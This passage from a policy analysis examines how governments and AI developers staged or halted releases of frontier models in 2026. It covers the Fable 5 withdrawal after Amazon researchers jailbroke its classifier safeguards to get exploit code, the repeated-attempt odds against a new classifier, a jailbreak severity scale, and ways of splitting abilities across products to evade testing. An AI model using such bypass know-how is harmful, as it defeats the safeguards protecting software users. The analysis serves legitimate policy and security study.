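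The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The public had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order had in effect recalled a product that, in Anthropic's words, it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

The legal basis was new and doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter was based on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and Anthropic's customers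 use its models remotely. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

### Whether the evidence justified the withdrawal

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

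The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. But the letter to Anthropic contained no specific details of the danger.

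Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. One source told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and "moved to fix or pause access". In a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official said the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

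Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

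Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 people signed it at first, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 two days later. The letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the order had a factual basis, according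 to O'Brien's Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The comparison with other models is the critics' best evidence. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of that ability. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and someone else might have used the same trick on harder targets. A gap in Fable's safeguards also matters more than the same gap in a weaker model, because only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos.

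Anthropic says it designed the safeguards with this problem in mind. Fable's classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers, block clearly dangerous work and also many requests that are probably harmless. A trick that gets slightly past them should therefore still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks a safety margin, and says Amazon's technique got no further than that margin. This is plausible, but Anthropic had a great deal to gain from that conclusion.

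Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency withdrawal.

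On the public evidence, the government had reason to demand a quick repair but not to remove the whole model. The halt rule proposed earlier for the hypothetical model applies only when someone can bypass the safeguards and get severely harmful help, and nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique allowed this. Classified evidence might change that judgement.

Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, denied that the dispute was connected to the export order, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Outsiders could not check his denial because they had no published standard for comparing the government's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment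 of other companies.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

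Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because under trusted access the government knew who would use it. Fable 5 was for the public and depended on safeguards that officials no longer trusted. Semafor also reported an earlier US worry that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the commitments Lutnick relied on in his letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it would release current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce could require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

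Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

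The dispute also showed that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
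- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain. It would probably score high on ease, because a simple request was enough. The published outline has no rule for combining such scores and no threshold for government action, and a staging law would need both to use the scale.

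### GPT-5.6 Sol and its first 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that, at the government's request, it was first releasing the model to a small group of trusted partners and had told the government who they were. About 20 customers got access, but OpenAI did not name them publicly. Techopedia reported that Lutnick had telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without approval.

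OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company also gave its own reasons for a phased release. Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, but OpenAI acknowledged that its tests could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools. It wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work.

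The public got the model on 9 July, after 13 days. CAISI evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The concerns themselves, and how OpenAI resolved them, are much less clear. Nextgov could not establish whether the company had changed the models before releasing them (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026).

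This preview resembled the first stage of the hypothetical model, which also has 20 organisations but lasts 30 days. Suppose OpenAI's customers had used Sol as heavily as the organisations in that stage, running about 433,000 sessions in 13 days. Even if they had no serious incidents and would have detected any that occurred, the true rate could have been as high as 7 per million, or about 2,800 incidents a month at 400 million monthly sessions. The release also had no equivalent of stage 2. The preview could have exposed common faults and overactive filters, but any assurance about rare harms had to come from CAISI's tests and OpenAI's own.

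### The framework that the government did not publish

The executive order's 60-day deadline was 1 August. Two days later the White House said the voluntary framework had been complete by then, but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the capability test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official said the White House did not intend to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

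On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. By then, a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release, partly because secrecy may favour large companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

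The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. Developers could train a model to do well on known test questions, and foreign governments might learn from a detailed threshold which abilities American officials fear most. But neither reason applies to how long a review lasts, who decides or how to challenge a decision, all of which California publishes for driverless cars.

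Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how the government has used the framework since. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but that was before the framework was complete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November. Outsiders cannot know whether any of these counted as covered models, how long officials had access to them or what changes officials requested unless the companies or the government disclose it. OpenAI said it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

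### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and deployment, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

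The outside assessment and the board committee could make it harder for executives to ignore warnings. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that companies should police themselves. The measures might eventually become law, according to its text. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

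The White House went further than self-policing in October, when it issued the reporting mandate described earlier.

### How the releases compare with a staging law

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order against Anthropic. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had and whether it had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it. A staging law would answer most of these questions before any model was released.

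| Design step | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | None; one official described the bar as "Mythos level or above" | None |
| Defined stage | Partly: a list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | Partly: about 20 approved customers |
| Deadline for a decision | None made public | None made public |
| Condition for wider access | None announced beforehand; Commerce cited Anthropic's commitments afterwards | None made public |
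| Appeal | Talks with officials, and a customer's lawsuit | Talks with officials |
| Verified correction | Yes, for one technique: a new classifier, which CAISI tested | Unknown |

The government did best on correction. Anthropic changed a specific safeguard, CAISI tested the change, and the public got the model back within three weeks. Officials also treated the two versions differently, so defenders had access to Mythos 5 several days before the public had access to Fable 5.

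The lack of a published trigger for halting a release caused the most trouble. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release but still received an order three days later. With a published rule, the company could have known which kind of jailbreak would lead to a halt and how many hours it had to respond. Officials could then have judged Anthropic by whether it met the deadline, which might have reduced the argument over its attitude.

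A staged release of Fable 5 itself would probably have helped too. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos models since the spring, but with fewer safeguards, so their experience was little evidence of whether Fable's safeguards would hold. If Anthropic had first given Fable 5 to a few hundred companies and invited Amazon to attack it, the technique might have been discovered within days. The repair would then have interrupted those companies' use of the model instead of the whole public's.

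The emergency order also received little independent checking. Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require such a review for letters of this kind. The customer's lawsuit could have tested Commerce's authority, but Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Voluntary on paper and in practice

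The executive order makes joining the government's review voluntary, and OpenAI's limited preview was formally a response to a request. But the request came soon after the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. One person familiar with the events told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime."

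Anthropic was in a similar position once the controls ended. It no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners. Its testing and reporting commitments were formally voluntary, but the Commerce Department could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep them.

By contrast, the September accord appears to be voluntary in practice as well. A company that neglected its audits would face embarrassment and perhaps the government's anger, but no fixed penalty.

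This mixture lets the government act quickly, and it relaxed the restrictions just as fast once it was satisfied. But a developer that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to contest a weak decision. The settlements also give the next developer no precedent to rely on, because the government has not published the standard it applied to either company.

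## What delay costs, who gets early access, and how stages are bypassed

OpenAI complained that its government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 Sol kept a better tool from people who defend computer systems. A staging law would have the same drawback. It would also favour the organisations that get early access, and developers and attackers would look for ways to bypass it.

### What people lose by waiting

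Medicines offer the clearest measure of this loss. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 76,000 years of life among Medicare patients, or about five months for each patient who got one of the drugs. Patients would have lost those years by waiting for regular approval. The three most valuable approvals added about 17,000 years each, while the other 87 added an average of about 280. Holding back one of the top three would have lost patients about 60 times as many years of life as holding back a typical one, and officials could not be sure in advance which drugs would be the most valuable.

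Delaying an AI model usually harms each person less, because most people can use the previous model or a rival's in the meantime, but many more people have to wait. Over the 172 days that the hypothetical model takes to reach full access, the public misses about 2.2 billion sessions with it. If the new model would succeed where the old one fails in one of every 50 sessions, users miss 44 million better results. If the only fault were the one in the earlier example, staging would prevent at most the roughly 27 incidents expected during a ten-day repair. To justify the delay, each incident would have to be at least as bad as losing 1.6 million better results.

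A harm as small as a deleted file does not justify a long delay, though a death might. Long stages are therefore worth the delay only for models that might do severe harm or have many faults, or that attackers could use before defenders are ready. If some people need the model urgently, a regulator can give them early access and keep the stages the same length for everyone else.

### The PHP head start

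Cancer patients gain nothing when other patients have to wait for a drug, but everyone who relies on a program is safer if its maintainers can repair a flaw before attackers find it.

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The release date comes from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

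| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI separately reports the same underlying fault |
| 24 August | Google's security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' reference numbers start circulating on online forums |
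| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix more than six hours early |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, a day ahead of plan |

The defenders needed the 71 days between the first report and the release. The flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses, so a careless repair could have broken many other programs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Wiz, Cloudflare and others used the time to help prepare protections before the flaws became public.

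A PHP developer saw the first signs of the fault in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it at the time, and the small security team could not agree on a repair. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls a "structural failure". The team made the repair its top priority only after the August reports showed how dangerous the fault was.

It is less clear that restricting access to AI models created this head start. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) credits Patch the Planet with giving open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. The PHP Foundation used one of these, Daybreak Red, to check reports and exploits, but Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif said it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the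 model. Sol had been public for 33 days when Calif reported the flaw, so a skilled attacker could have used it to look for the same flaw. The case is good evidence for paying defenders to search first and keeping their findings secret, but weaker evidence for restricting the model itself.

The case also suggests how long a defensive stage should last. Calif took 12 days to find the flaw and the maintainers took another 71 to release a fix, for a total of 83 days. At that pace, OpenAI's 13-day preview of Sol would have ended one day after a flaw was found. The hypothetical model's first two stages last 110 days, including the waits for late reports, so website owners would have 27 days to install the fix before the first members of the public got the model.

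### How the leak shortened it

The forum user who started the leak did not know of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said people everywhere immediately began looking for the flaws and trying to write exploits. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack. For almost a day, attackers knew the flaws existed while most website owners had no fix to install.

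Chainguard made this worse. It had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. It published early, which let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the evidence does not support those reports. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, which would mean that secrecy had already begun to fail.

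More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, as did government websites in four other European countries. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The known damage is small for software on so many websites, but the shutdowns and the rush to update may have prevented more. The first repair was also incomplete, and PHP had to fix part of it again in November, along with other critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

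A secret becomes harder to keep as more organisations learn it. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100. A staging law can let thousands of defenders use a model, but only those who need to repair a flaw should learn its details. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new five-stage plan for handling such flaws lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of them first. An organisation that breaks an embargo should stop receiving advance notice of later fixes.

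Defenders also need money for repairs. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with few resources, but access mainly produces more reports for maintainers to read. Between July and October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A law could charge developers a levy to pay for this work. At one cent a session, a levy on the hypothetical model would raise only $210,000 in the first two stages but $4 million a month at general access, so the money for early repairs would have to come from models already on sale.

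### Who gets in first

Early access is valuable to ordinary businesses too. An accounting firm in stage 2 would have the hypothetical model about 130 days before it was fully open, long enough to win customers from a competitor that had to wait.

In the United States, much of the criticism has been about who knows the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing on the unpublished framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that the framework will entrench closed models that customers regard as government-approved. By Nolan's account, it appears to leave out open-weight models, and their makers don't know whether they could submit one for review. Being left out could also help developers trying to catch up, by giving them fewer obligations. Nobody has yet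 shown that a small developer has lost business because of the framework, and its secrecy makes that hard to check.

Representative Trahan objected to how officials chose which customers got new models. In a statement quoted by O'Brien, she said the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access", with "No law. No process. No oversight." She wants a civilian agency to make these choices, where the public can question them. She is right about the lack of process, but somebody has to choose who gets access when a release stage has limited places.

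Published eligibility rules would remove most of the discretion. For stage 2 of the hypothetical model, an applicant might have to verify its identity, accept monitoring, name a person responsible for the model's use and keep its old system running. The regulator could then divide the 2,000 places as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| Group | Places | How the regulator fills them |
|---|---|---|
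| Maintainers of widely used software, and operators of critical infrastructure | 500 | By the number of people who depend on them |
| Organisations with fewer than 50 staff | 600 | By lottery within each sector |
| Larger organisations | 600 | By lottery within each sector |
| Independent researchers | 250 | By an academic panel |
| Reserve | 50 | By successful appeal |

A lottery also creates a comparison group. Applicants who qualified but missed out should resemble those who got places, so the regulator could compare incidents in the two groups, as in the randomised trial suggested earlier. Sector quotas keep banks or software firms from taking most of the places, so the regulator also learns more from the stage. But a place reserved for a retailer might have done more good at a hospital.

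Researchers need their own places in early access because a developer has reason to leave out its critics. Foreign organisations should be eligible in every group unless the regulator gives a specific security reason to exclude them. Governments across Europe and in the United States rely on the same PHP code, so a rule that excluded foreign maintainers would leave American websites exposed too.

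Appeals need an independent decision within about ten days, because a 60-day stage could otherwise end before the appeal is decided. Because of the reserve, a successful applicant does not displace anyone.

Developers also need published rules for the review, and small companies should pay little or nothing for tests. Even so, a long review would hurt a start-up with one model more than a large company that can keep selling its previous model.

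### How developers and attackers get round the stages

A developer could open its model to everyone in a country without a staging law while European users were still in stage 1. The limits would still protect Europeans from faults in the product, but not from a fraudster who used the model abroad. A staging law should therefore count users worldwide and keep a developer out of the domestic market if it exceeds the limits elsewhere. The EU and the United States could probably enforce such a rule because developers want access to their customers. A small country could not, and even a large one has little power over a developer that doesn't need its market.

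Splitting an ability across products is harder to detect. Suppose one product finds an exploitable flaw in 30% of attempts, and another turns such a flaw into a working attack in 30%. Neither would complete an attack when tested separately. Someone who used both would succeed in 9% of attempts, and would have a 61% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The regulator should therefore test a developer's products together, with the best tools that any of them offers. But users can also combine products from different companies. Constantin reports that Wiz found the PHP flaws with tools that included its own, a Google model and an OpenAI model. A government body such as CAISI could test the most common combinations, though nobody could test them all.

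A strict staging law gives developers more reason to keep their strongest model for internal use. A developer could run the model and sell the results, such as a list of flaws in a customer's software. No customer would use the model directly, so the stages would never begin. The law can close this gap by treating paid work for outsiders as outside use, no matter who runs the model. For work that stays within the company, the law would have to rely on staged internal access. Nolan reports that under the US framework, a developer's employees would have limited access to a model during its government review. The limit would last at most 30 days and apply only to developers that volunteer. A regulator also has to know that a model exists, so it would still depend on reports of large training runs and on whistleblowers.

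Attackers can also wait for a rival developer to publish the weights of an equally capable model, probably within the few months estimated earlier. A staging law can delay such a release only if the developer is subject to it.

### Whether resilience could replace stages

If capable models will spread anyway, perhaps governments should prepare for them instead of delaying them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the best-known recent case for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In the 2026 essay, the three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to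 remain widely available, so making models safe and restricting their spread cannot be the only defences. They call societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

Two other publications support the complaint of neglect. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observes that the AI debate has detailed plans for building and aligning models but little discussion of preparing society for them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

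Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. California's permits suggest that a government can limit a technology in steps and still let it spread, so a staging law need not become that kind of obstacle. It would become one if officials kept extending a stage without saying what the extra time was for.

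The PHP case suggests that delay and resilience are both necessary. In 2024 the maintainers had time but lacked the staff and decision process to use it. In 2026 they had more staff and clearer evidence, but without 71 days of secrecy they would have had to write the repair while attackers exploited the flaw.

Better defences can also shorten the stages. Suppose a flaw takes 12 days to find and 71 to repair, as in PHP, and most website owners need another 90 days to install the fix. The 90 days is an assumption, but many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the fixes came out. The total of 173 days, or nearly six months, just fits within a six-month lead over open models, but not a four-month one. If better-funded maintainers halved the repair time, the total would fall to about four and a half months. Automatic updates might save even more time.

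A staging law could therefore specify what must be done during the delay. For a model that is good at hacking, the regulator could withhold general access until the maintainers of the 50 most widely used programs have repaired the critical flaws that early users found. This requirement should expire once an equally capable open model appears. Otherwise, one understaffed project could delay the release without protecting anyone. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (2025)* proposes a method for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is to risks from advanced AI. A release decision needs narrower measures, such as the share of servers that run the repaired software.

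Resilience cannot replace stages for finding faults in the model itself. If a model deletes customers' files, the developer has to discover the fault while few people are exposed to it, however well the rest of society has prepared.

The hardest case is an open-weight model that comes from outside the law's jurisdiction and could help someone make a pathogen. The staged-release rules would not apply to it. Defences such as vaccine factories and better ventilation can take years to build, so a domestic lead of a few months would be too short, and governments would have to start building them before such a model exists.
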